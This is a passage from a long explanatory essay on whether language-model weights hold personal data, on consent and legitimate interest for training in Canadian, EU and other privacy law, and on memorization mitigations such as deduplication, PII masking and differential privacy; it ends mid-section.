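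An inference must also be reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently. In one of the draft's examples, an analyst infers every salary in an organization but gets only one right and can't tell which, so the technique doesn't meet this test. An attacker with 256 candidate phone numbers for Odile is in a similar position until they start calling them, so whether an inference counts could depend on how easily it can be checked.

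If someone can extract even one customer's address from a model, the GDPR would probably cover all of the model's weights. A dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data counts entirely as personal data if its holder doesn't treat the two separately, and nobody can readily separate the weights that store one customer's address from the rest.

#### Whose means count

The draft weakens some popular objections. The people who might identify someone can include neighbors, former colleagues, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals. The EDPB warns against assuming that a holder has no motive to identify anyone. This conflicts with the view, which Francis and colleagues attribute to the lawyer David Rosenthal, that the user must also have an interest in identifying the person. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, similarly argues that whether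 a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompt and who sees the output.

A legal ban on extraction generally counts as a barrier, as the Hamburg authority suggested, unless there is evidence that people ignore it. A contract clause does not count as a legal ban. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper, so a model judged anonymous today may not remain so.

Neither the ruling nor the draft works through the case of a published model. Applied to Heron, they would probably lead to these results:

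| Holder | Why | Status of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It gave the file to people who can extract data | Personal data |
| A firm that downloads the file to summarize invoices | It could use a published attack or hire someone to do so | Personal data |
| A cloud company that stores the file for that firm | It acts on the firm's instructions, so the firm's position decides | Personal data |
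| A clinic with a locked device that runs Heron behind well-tested filters | It can't reach the weights or get personal data out | Possibly anonymous |

### California's wording

California amended its privacy act to recognize that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The amendment took effect in January 2025, according to Willkie's *California Enacts 17 AI Bills in 2024* (2024).

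California's AB 1008 does not clearly settle the legal status of model weights. Francis and colleagues report that an earlier draft named the model weights of neural networks, while the final text refers to systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Letter on AB 1008* (2024), sent before the governor signed the bill, warned that neither the bill nor the existing act defines "systems". An analysis for legislators suggested that a company could meet a deletion request by filtering answers, leaving the person out of training data, fine-tuning the model or editing its parameters. That list suggests the drafters cared mainly about outputs. Stout also concludes that California regulates practices and outputs rather than weights, but doesn't discuss AB 1008.

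"Capable of outputting" is a broader test than memorization. A chatbot that finds a woman's phone number by searching the web meets the test, even if its weights hold nothing about her. But the act exempts much publicly available information, so it may not cover a number she printed in a directory herself.

### Copies of works in weights

In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled on a similar question in copyright law, finding for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs almost word for word. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, even though the lyrics existed in them only as probability values. This reasoning is close to the EDPB's and contradicts Hamburg's.

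The same month, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in Getty Images' case against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge found that the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures and were therefore not an infringing copy. The rulings differ partly because the Munich court had the lyrics in evidence. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither interpreted the GDPR.

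### What the memorization dispute decides

The evidence doesn't support the idea that every correct answer a model gives about a person is a good guess. If it were, the Hamburg authority would be right about the weights, even if its argument about tokens were wrong. But GPT-4o usually gave famous people's birth dates correctly in response to short prompts, without any attack. Those dates are personal data, and under the Board's test, that is probably enough to keep a large general-purpose chatbot model from being anonymous, even if it has memorized nothing about anyone else.

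The dispute over rare details matters more for what the law can do for a particular person. Luo and colleagues may well be right that models mostly guess when asked about people who appear only a few times in the training data. In that case the GDPR would apply to Heron's file because it contains data about celebrities and ferry customers, but the file would contain nothing about Odile to correct or delete. If they are wrong, every copy of the file contains her number, and she would have to find out who has a copy.

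## Consent, other legal grounds and individual rights

A developer that collects web pages and trains a model on them handles personal data and needs a legal ground for doing so, whatever the legal status of the finished model's weights. The GDPR lists six grounds, including consent. Canadian law requires companies to get consent unless a specific exception applies. Neither the GDPR nor Canadian law offers a convincing way to get consent for text that a crawler copied from the web.

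### Why consent is hard to apply

A developer would find it hard to get consent from everyone who appears in its training text. The Common Crawl archive alone contains more than 250 billion pages, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The developer has no contract with the people on those pages and usually no address for them. To ask someone for permission to use their data, it would have to work out which person of that name a page refers to and how to reach them, and so build a file on them.

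Her answer would settle only part of the matter, because other people also write about her. The choir posted the concert programme, and a customer might mention her bad back in a review. They can agree to the use of their own words but can't consent for Odile. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it was reasonable to assume such posts were lawful. The regulators replied that many people don't know posts about them exist.

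Refusing wouldn't protect her from attribute inference either, because the model learns the relevant patterns from other people's data. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum described how the few people who disclose a fact about themselves make it possible to infer the same fact about others who resemble them.

Consent also has to be for a particular purpose, and much of the text used to train AI models was written before that purpose existed. Someone who joined a forum in 2009 could not have agreed at the time to have their posts used to train a chatbot.

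Anyone who gives consent can also withdraw it, but training makes a withdrawal hard to carry out. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that each adjustment of the weights depends on all the earlier ones, and that no index links a piece of text to the changes it caused. If Odile withdrew her consent, the developer could leave her data out of the next model, but the current one would keep whatever it had learned from it.

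Most of these obstacles are much smaller when the text comes from a chatbot's own users. The company can ask for their consent before the first message, and it knows whose chats to leave out if they say no. But users can still type in facts about other people, as Odile's customer did with her email.

### Critics and defenders of consent

Privacy scholars criticized consent long before chatbots. Daniel Solove, an American law professor, argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even careful people can't manage their privacy one decision at a time. Too many organizations ask for consent, and the harm often comes later, when someone combines data that looked harmless separately. In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove concluded that most consent in privacy law is a fiction. He proposed letting such consent authorize only a narrow range of uses and putting duties on the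 companies that rely on it.

Defenders of consent object that under the main alternative, a balancing test, the developer is the first to weigh its own interests against Odile's, and she may never hear the result. A consent rule lets her decide beforehand. Canadian courts have tied the federal privacy law to autonomy and dignity, and Quebec's regulator argues that in practice consent is what gives people control over their information.

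The case for requiring consent is stronger when a company already deals with the people concerned. When Meta planned to train on the public posts of adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU, noyb argued that it should ask its users to opt in. Meta relied on legitimate interest and offered an objection form instead. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the training, so a company may not need consent even when it could ask for it.

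### The Canadian findings on OpenAI

Canada's federal privacy regulator and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published joint findings on OpenAI in May 2026, three years after opening their investigation. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI refused to let the regulators inspect its systems, citing security and confidentiality, so they relied on its written answers, interviews with staff and their own tests of the chatbot.

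More than 99% of the text used for pre-training came from publicly accessible web pages, and OpenAI licensed the rest. It removed some categories of site, such as those with adult or pirated content and, for GPT-4, those that aggregate personal information, but kept social media, discussion forums and sites aimed at children. The regulators rejected OpenAI's description of the personal data as "incidental" because the company had collected so much of it. They accepted that building a chatbot is a legitimate purpose and that a model needs examples of how personal details fit into sentences, but found the collection far too broad.

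#### Why implied consent failed

Under the federal law, a person's conduct can sometimes imply consent without explicit agreement. OpenAI relied on this implied consent. It argued that training brings large benefits and needs a great deal of text, that nobody could notify each person individually, and that it published its practices and let people opt out.

The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators applied guidelines under which a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive or if people would not reasonably expect the use. They found that both conditions applied to OpenAI. The training text necessarily included medical details, political and religious beliefs and information about children. OpenAI cited an Alberta court ruling that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. The regulators accepted that adults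 who publish their own information may expect less privacy, but people were not familiar with ChatGPT as they were with search engines. A chatbot also writes new text that may be false, whereas a search engine links to existing pages.

An opt-out didn't make the argument valid, because people who had never heard of the training had no reason to look for one. OpenAI also couldn't use the exemption for "publicly available" information, which covers much less than a crawler can reach. British Columbia's list covers directories, registries and publications but not social media. Odile's trade directory entry might qualify there, but her forum posts would not.

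The same three regulators said OpenAI also needed express consent to train on users' chats. OpenAI showed its warning only once, and people using ChatGPT without an account saw it after sending their first message. All four regulators still considered the use of some chats proportionate, because OpenAI used a small subset, separated the chats from user accounts and filtered out identifiers.

#### Requests for access, correction and deletion

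OpenAI gives people access to training data about them only if it can link the data directly and uniquely to them, for example through an email address or phone number. Someone with a common name and no such identifier learns only whether the name appears.

If someone reports an error, OpenAI checks the person's identity and whether the chatbot produces the false statement. It may then try to correct the model by fine-tuning. If that doesn't work, it adds verified details, such as the person's name, to a blocklist. Filters check users' prompts and the chatbot's answers against this list, and stop the chatbot from answering questions about the person or showing the blocked details.

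OpenAI handles deletion requests with the same blocklist and also filters the details out of future training runs. It may refuse a request if it considers the person a public figure, generally someone with a Wikipedia page. Canadian law gives people no explicit right to deletion, but they can withdraw consent, and companies must not keep data without a reason.

Odile could probably prove that her phone number is hers and have OpenAI block it. But to claim the posts she wrote under a nickname, she would have to tell OpenAI that the nickname is hers, which is the link she wanted to keep secret. The regulators noted that the process leaves a gap for people whom OpenAI can't verify, and that the company gave no figures on how many requests fail for this reason. They accepted that blocking might be the only workable substitute for correction.

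They were also concerned about accuracy. OpenAI had never measured how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right about individuals. Its later tests of other models without web search found accuracy between 15.5% and 70% on questions about people, averaging 41%. It reported that a version of GPT-5 had error rates of 3.7% without web search and 1.0% with it when writing biographies. Those biographies were of notable people, so the rates don't show how accurate the model would be about Odile.

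OpenAI now also handles correction requests by prompting the model to search the web when someone asks about the person. The model then answers from the pages it finds instead of from what it memorized, so its answer is only as accurate as those pages.

#### The masking tool and the retired models

After the regulators sent their preliminary findings, OpenAI told them about a new tool that finds and masks identifying details in text before training. It uses context to tell private individuals from public figures and fictional characters. It can mask a politician's home address but leave the office address. If a forum post describes someone's illness, the tool can remove the name and leave the description.

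After OpenAI fine-tuned the tool on a small part of a public benchmark of personal data, it caught 98–99% of the items on that benchmark and wrongly flagged 3–6%. OpenAI also compared the tool with human labels on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts and reported substantial agreement. Neither test used ordinary crawled pages, and the regulators didn't run the tool themselves.

Suppose the tool misses 2% of phone numbers and Odile's is on five pages. If each miss is independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one copy gets through (1 − 0.98⁵), and almost no chance that all five do. Masking would then protect her well, since models memorize mainly what they see repeatedly. But a tool that fails on one directory's layout will probably fail on similar layouts, so the misses may well cluster. Masking also doesn't stop a model from inferring facts about her, and OpenAI keeps the unfiltered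 text.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, did not build its current models on either, and used the tool throughout the current models' development. The federal regulator considered that this ended the unlawful use. The retirements are weaker evidence that the investigation changed anything, because OpenAI regularly replaces old models with better ones.

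The regulators' preliminary recommendations included "untraining" the models, or showing why that was impossible, and no longer collecting text from sources such as social media and forums. OpenAI's final commitments include neither. The company promised clearer notices, more readable data exports, controls on retired datasets, and tests of a rule that would stop its models giving the names and birth dates of public figures' children. It also agreed to report to the regulators every quarter.

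#### Four regulators, different outcomes

The four offices agreed on most of the facts and parted over consent for crawled text.

| Regulator | Outcome on consent | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Breach, conditionally resolved | With the new safeguards and greater public awareness of AI, OpenAI may now rely on implied consent |
| British Columbia | Breach, unresolved | People must voluntarily give their information to the company for an obvious purpose, or receive a notice and a chance to decline |
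| Alberta | Breach, unresolved | The law sets similar conditions |
| Quebec | Breach, unresolved | OpenAI couldn't show that people had been properly informed or, where necessary, had consented |

The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta reached the strictest conclusion. According to the overview, OpenAI's models use scraped data for which it "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent" under the two provinces' laws. No safeguard can fix this, because Odile never gave OpenAI her information. Yet the two regulators declined to rule on models they had not examined, and they joined in monitoring whether OpenAI keeps its promises instead of ordering it to stop.

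Quebec left more room for consent. Its regulator thinks people could validly consent if a website clearly told them, when they posted, that others might collect the text to train AI. The developer would have to check this for each source and, when in doubt, leave out material about third parties or children under 14. This would be difficult for a crawl of billions of pages but feasible for licensed archives, where the contract can require it. The regulator also wants OpenAI to train on users' chats only if they turn that setting on.

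The federal solution drew the sharpest criticism. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the Canadian privacy law scholar Scassa (2026) calls consent "a hot mess" and says the federal regulator's version of implied consent "moves closer to fantasy". She blames the statute more than the regulator. In her view, the office used implied consent as a substitute for legitimate interest because Canadian law has no such ground. European law openly allows this kind of balancing of interests, under explicit conditions.

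The federal regulator acknowledges that future training text will probably still include information about private individuals, some of it written by others without their knowledge. Those people have not consented in any ordinary sense, and I think the safeguards are the real reason for the decision. Dufresne (2026), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, also called for the law to be modernized. Scassa notes that Quebec, the only one of these jurisdictions to have updated its law recently, was the least accommodating to OpenAI, so new legislation wouldn't necessarily make training easier.

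### Legitimate interest in Europe

The EDPB similarly says in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted for consultation in July 2026, that consent would "most probably" not be an applicable ground, because developers have no direct relationship with the people concerned and can't identify them all beforehand. Publishing something online does not amount to consent, and neither does running a website without a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

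That leaves legitimate interest for most private developers. It has three conditions, and a developer must meet all of them:

1. **A legitimate interest.** The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. **Necessity.** The processing must serve that interest, and no equally effective, less intrusive method may exist. A narrower crawl or artificial data might be such a method.
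3. **Balancing.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

Heron is a fictitious open-weight model trained on web text that lists Odile. Its developer would easily meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet for her phone number. A model may need to learn what phone numbers look like, but it could learn that from invented ones, so the developer should be able to filter hers out by format.

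Under the balancing test, Odile's expectations matter. The EDPB thinks people are more likely to expect reuse of material they made public themselves, such as her advertisement, than of posts on a platform that blocks scrapers. It suggests leaving out data that people can't reasonably know is accessible, possibly including an online directory where anyone can look up a person's name, address and contact details.

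Safeguards can tip the legitimate interest balancing test in the developer's favor. In the EDPB's examples, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, without protecting them or limiting misuse, can't rely on legitimate interest. A developer of a text model may generally pass the test if it uses only freely accessible material that people clearly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits memorization, publishes its sources and helps people use their rights. A general crawl doesn't meet these conditions, because it collects a great deal that people wrote about others.

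#### Models connected to web search

The draft also covers surveillance, saying that people may censor themselves if they fear that someone will use a model to identify them behind an anonymous account, "especially if the AI model is connected to a web search tool". In experiments by Lermen and colleagues, agents identified the people behind pseudonymous posts, so this fear is more than theoretical.

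This risk does not fit well in a balancing test for training, though, because leaving Odile's posts out of the training text would not stop an agent from finding them on the web. The risk is relevant to whether and how a company should connect a model to search, which is a separate use of personal data with its own balancing test.

#### Sensitive data

The GDPR prohibits processing data about matters such as health, political opinions and sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one. Any large crawl will contain such data, so a literal reading of the prohibition would make large crawls unlawful.

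The EDPB looks for a way out in a 2019 judgment on search engines, *GC and Others*. The Court of Justice held there that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", in practice when someone asks it to remove a result. The draft allows developers to use this reasoning if their activity resembles a search engine's in relevant ways, they collect sensitive data only incidentally, and they can't tell in advance which pages contain it. They must also take measures at every stage:

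- Before collection, they define precise criteria and exclude sites that are likely to hold such data.
- After collection, they delete the sensitive data they find, and delete it on request if the person gives a plausible indication that it is sensitive.
- During development, they test the model against extraction attacks and add output filters.
- After release, they monitor the model's answers and act when sensitive data appears.

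The developer of a model like Heron can't take the last measure once people have downloaded the weights. The EDPB doesn't say whether such a developer can use the reasoning at all.

#### Deletion and objection

The EDPB says that "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" with current techniques. It hopes that better methods will provide an alternative to filters and retraining. For now, much of the protection has to come before the data enters a model. The draft suggests an opt-out list that people can join before the developer collects anything, and a right to object in advance without conditions.

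Odile's rights to access, correct and delete her data depend on whether the developer can identify her. If it doesn't need to know who people are, the GDPR doesn't require it to find out just to answer their requests. She can regain these rights by supplying information that identifies her. The exemption doesn't cover the right to object, but she would still have to show the developer which data are hers. She also has to know that the developer has her data. The draft accepts that a developer may publish a general notice if contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort. In that case, she would need to find the notice of every developer that crawled the directory.

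#### Criticism in the consultation

Privacy World (2026), a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that the EDPB admits the limits of the technology and then ignores them when setting requirements. A developer can't write precise criteria for a crawl because it learns what the crawl contains only afterwards. Output filters hide personal data without removing it, so a balancing test that counts them in the developer's favor rewards effort more than any reduction in harm.

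The blog also criticizes the comparison with search engines. When a search engine removes a result, the person affected can check that it is gone, but a developer can only filter what its model outputs. The blog concludes that the resulting standard is a well-documented record of diligence, and that the EDPB should say so openly.

The point about search engines is hard to answer for open-weight models. The argument against filters is overstated for a chatbot that a company runs itself, because if a filter reliably stops strangers from getting Odile's number, she is better off even if the weights still hold it. The EDPB's list also includes removing duplicates, which limits what the model memorizes in the first place.

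The EDPB set a consultation period until 30 October. In *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, Hengesbaugh doubts that the final version will differ much. Hengesbaugh also advises companies to expect regulators to ask first for their written balancing assessment, which supports the view that documentation will matter a lot.

### Laws that drop the consent requirement

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing part of this approach into the GDPR. The amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to the balancing test. People would get an unconditional right to object, whereas at present a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. The proposal would also permit leftover sensitive data in training sets, provided that the developer tries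 to avoid it and removes what it finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's answers. Parliament and the member states have to agree before any of this becomes law.

An unconditional right to object would strengthen Odile's legal position, but in practice it would work only if she objected before the training run, because the proposal doesn't make it any easier to delete data from a model's weights.

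South Korea and Singapore already allow some training without consent. July 2024 guidance from South Korea's privacy regulator lets developers use publicly available personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, with safeguards and a balancing test much like Europe's. Singapore's law normally requires consent but exempts publicly available data. Guidance from 2024 adds that companies may train AI on customer data they already hold, without asking again, if the purpose is to improve their business. Japan's regulator proposed in 2025 to waive consent for collecting sensitive data when a company uses it only to produce statistics, a category that would include some AI development.

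These laws let a developer use Odile's data without pretending that she agreed, but they protect her to different degrees. A balancing test requires the developer to consider her interests, while a plain exemption for public data requires much less.

### What the pressure on developers achieved

The clearest case for strict data protection law is how companies responded when regulators confronted them. In spring 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had no valid legal ground for training on personal data. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with getting OpenAI to publish a privacy notice, introduce a training opt-out and add age checks within weeks.

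Similar pressure led other companies to change their plans. In June 2024 noyb filed complaints in 11 countries against Meta's plan to train on users' posts, and the Irish regulator persuaded the company to pause. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, a better objection form and filters. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

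In November 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the media. This was the only final GDPR decision on the launch of a generative AI service. A court in Rome, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the decision on 18 March.

The court ruled on whether the Italian authority had the power to act, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, this was the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and the only one the court decided. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the regulator where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish company in February 2024, after the conduct in question but before the fine, and the court held that the Italian authority had then lost its competence. PPC Land (2026) reports that the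 court's full reasoning became available only on 28 May.

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga find the reasoning unpersuasive and warn of an enforcement gap for the period around ChatGPT's launch. A company could break the rules, then open an office in another country and leave the first regulator unable to punish it.

noyb's complaints about false statements have also made little visible progress. The Austrian authority passed the 2024 complaint about a wrong birthday to Ireland that September. There seems to be no published decision on it, or on the Norwegian case of the man whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer.

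It is harder to say how much consent itself changed OpenAI's conduct. Italy demanded a valid legal ground, which could be consent or legitimate interest. In Canada consent was central, because OpenAI had no other ground for most of its training text, so the federal regulator could make its approval depend on safeguards. Dufresne says that OpenAI took steps to improve privacy "following our investigation", and the masking tool appeared in OpenAI's reply to the preliminary findings. But by then OpenAI was facing regulators in many countries, and it would have had reason to build such a tool anyway to avoid embarrassing answers.

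Consent should remain the rule for users' chats, because companies can ask users directly. For crawled text, I think the Canadian approach secured real safeguards but has a serious drawback. If nearly every large developer is in breach, regulators choose which breaches to forgive, and companies with the money to negotiate for three years do best. Legitimate interest with enforceable conditions could require the same masking and opt-outs without pretending that Odile consented. It would need regulators willing to enforce the conditions, and in Europe, ChatGPT's launch has so far led to a single fine, which no longer stands.

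## Reducing memorization before and during training

Regulators in Canada and Europe have pressed developers to keep personal details out of their models from the start, because they are hard to delete from the weights later. A developer can remove repeated text, remove or mask personal details, or change the training procedure so that no single passage has much influence. These methods reduce what a model can recall, but they don't directly reduce attribute inference or retrieval. A chatbot could still estimate Odile Brannock's age from posts that someone pastes in, or find the choir's programme on the web.

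### Deduplication

Models memorize mainly text that is repeated in their training data, so removing copies is an obvious defense. Exact deduplication deletes long strings that appear more than once. Near-duplicate removal deletes whole documents that closely resemble another, such as two postings of the same advertisement with different dates.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on three versions of C4, a large collection of web text: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated strings of 50 tokens. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the models trained on the cleaned data produced about a tenth as much memorized text when they wrote without a prompt. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating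 Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, note that removing duplicates also speeds up training without making the model's predictions worse.

Deduplication helped much less in tests on other models. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman and colleagues (2023) compared Pythia models trained with and without deduplication and found that it reduced memorization only slightly. One possible reason is that training ran through the shorter, deduplicated dataset one and a half times, which brought back some of the repetition. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) attribute the small reduction to deduplication that was too coarse. For the C4 models, Carlini and colleagues suspected that the software had missed some near-duplicates, because exhaustively comparing hundreds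 of gigabytes of text isn't practical.

Deduplication software is especially likely to miss repeated contact details. Odile's name, trade and phone number take up perhaps 20 tokens. If ten directories print them in different layouts, no string of 50 tokens repeats and no two pages look alike, so the software keeps all ten. The model still trains on ten copies of her name followed by her number. In the *Hubble* experiment, varying the wording even improved models' recall of details from a name alone.

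Email signatures cause the same problem on a larger scale, because mail programs copy them into every message and quoted reply. In the Enron test by Makhlouf and colleagues, the one-fifth of addresses that appeared 14 or more times accounted for 83% of all addresses recovered. If a developer could cut each of these to between 6 and 13 copies, and they then leaked at the same rate as addresses that already have that many, the total recovered would fall from 1,843 to about 435. This would require software that counts copies of individual addresses rather than documents.

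Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of everything. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough for data such as bank passwords and medical records, which should not be in the training text at all.

### Filtering and masking

A developer can filter out whole pages or sites that contain personal data, but this also removes everything else on them. Masking replaces only the personal details, for example by putting a placeholder where a phone number was. For both methods, software has to find the personal data first.

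#### Pattern rules

The simplest software for finding personal data looks for fixed formats, such as ten digits in a row. It is fast enough for trillions of tokens, but many of its matches are not personal data. Subramani and colleagues used improved rules of this kind in their Pythia study, and their hand checks allow an estimate of how many matches in the Pile were real personal data.

| Type | Matches in the Pile | Estimated real items | Share real |
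|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| North American phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| The same, written with +1 | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

The rules check the surrounding text for signs of part numbers and book numbers, but they still flag other ten-digit strings that aren't phone numbers, such as 2147483647, the largest value that a common type of computer integer can hold, which begins with the area code for Dallas. Masking such strings probably does a model little harm. How much the rules miss is more important, but it is unknown because the researchers checked only what the rules had flagged. The phone rules also exclude numbers from the rest of the world by design.

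#### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns to interpret the surrounding words, so it can also find names and addresses, which have no fixed format. Subramani and colleagues considered such tools too slow for pre-training data, but newer ones are faster. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, probably the masking tool that the company described to Canadian regulators, labels every token in one pass and can run on a laptop. It looks for eight categories, including private people's names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords.

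The very good figures OpenAI gave those regulators came after fine-tuning on a small part of the benchmark. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the published model on 32 benchmarks without fine-tuning. The table shows the model's precision and recall on five of the English benchmarks.

| Type of text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General artificial text | 86% | 85% |
| Customer support | 46% | 84% |
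| Medical consultations | 32% | 82% |
| Legal questions | 31% | 81% |
| Financial documents | 64% | 49% |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft, on all of these. But its scores imply that in medical text it would miss nearly a fifth of the personal details, and two-thirds of what it masked would not be personal details. Uppala counted an item only if the model marked its exact beginning and end, so the results somewhat understate performance for privacy purposes.

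Privacy Filter's accuracy depends heavily on the type of detail. On a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers but only 0.49 for addresses and 0.40 for names. In a separate test on names in general text, it averaged 0.21 across seven languages in the Latin alphabet, 0.04 for Persian and 0.03 for Ukrainian. These scores are low partly because the tool is meant to leave public figures' names in the text. That doesn't explain the gap between alphabets, which probably means that people with Ukrainian or Persian names get less protection.

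The tool's developers also warn that it may miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions, among other things, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee of anonymity (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*).

No large developer seems to have published how much personal data remains in a web crawl after filtering. Google comes closest with a test of its finished models, described in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). It prompted the models with 50-token passages from a broad sample of the training data and checked whether they reproduced the text that followed word for word. Google's software found no personal information in the memorized outputs. But most passages in such a sample probably occur only once in the training data, and models rarely memorize those.

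#### Details without a format

If a forum post names Odile and describes her as "the only piano restorer in Saltmere" with a bad back, a detector could remove her name and still leave enough to identify her. This is partly by design. Privacy Filter often keeps context that its developers don't consider strongly linked to a person, and a model needs some of that context to learn about the world.

*Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, tested a method that needs no list of categories. A public model trained without the private data computes its loss on every short run of tokens in each passage. If the average loss exceeds a threshold, the developer leaves those tokens out of the training target. The new model still uses them as context but isn't trained to predict them. This works because private strings, like Odile's phone number, are hard to predict.

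The researchers fine-tuned an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on coding chats. They had planted a hundred invented values, such as usernames and account recovery codes, in a hundred different chats each. An attacker then received about three-quarters of each value and had 128 attempts at the rest. The attacker recovered 66.3% of the values after ordinary training and 2.3% after training with the strictest masking, and the masked model did about as well on the coding tasks. Privacy Filter did little to reduce extraction in this test.

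The same method made the model less likely to reproduce users' writing habits, which tools that search for names and numbers would miss. Ten invented users each had a harmless quirk, such as unnecessary parentheses, that could identify them as the author. The method reduced the share of tasks in which the model reproduced a quirk from 23.6% to 1.3%.

Both results concern computer code, where private strings stand out. On a broad benchmark of personal information in ordinary text, surprise worked less well than Privacy Filter, and a detector fine-tuned for that benchmark did far better than either. A rare fact about a medieval bishop is as hard for a model to predict as Odile's phone number. The researchers also warn that a model may still learn a masked detail from its context or from copies that the method missed.

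### Differential privacy

Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to find the personal details. It limits how much any one unit of training data, such as a passage, can change the finished model. Let D be the training data, D′ the same data without one unit, and A the training procedure, which involves chance. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every such pair, in either order, and for every set S of possible results:

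Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much more likely any result can become because of that one unit. A smaller ε gives more protection. δ is a tiny extra probability allowed beyond that limit.

The European Data Protection Board's draft test for memorization makes nearly the same comparison. Differential privacy doesn't prevent attribute inference, because the formula allows a model trained with Odile's posts to guess her age correctly if a model trained without them would.

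#### Clipping and noise

Developers usually get this guarantee by changing how the weights move at each training step. The gradient is the list of adjustments that would make the model predict a given example better. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights accordingly. The private version works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of each example separately.
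2. Clip it. If its length ‖g‖ exceeds a limit C, shrink it to that length by multiplying it by C / ‖g‖.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to every number in the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is a setting that the developer chooses.
4. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.

Clipping limits how much an unusual example, such as a page with a rare phone number, can change the weights, and the noise hides the effect that remains. The model still learns patterns that many examples share, because their gradients add up while the noise largely cancels out. Software tracks how much of the privacy budget each step uses.

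Early work on differentially private training used small models. In 2023, Lukas and colleagues found that the method reduced the leakage of personal details from fine-tuned GPT-2 models but did not eliminate it.

#### VaultGemma

Google used the method throughout the pre-training of VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences to keep the noise small relative to the useful signal.

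Google tested about a million training passages by giving the model 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google detected no memorization, even when counting near matches. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorized some text.

This made the model less capable. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of an ordinary model of the same size and of GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

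| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easier science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a scene continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

The largest relative loss is in trivia, the test that depends most on remembering individual facts.

VaultGemma still seems to be the largest language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the software behind it, reports that Google has also used differential privacy to fine-tune models with several billion parameters. This protects only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model memorized in ordinary pre-training stays in the weights.

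#### One sequence or one person

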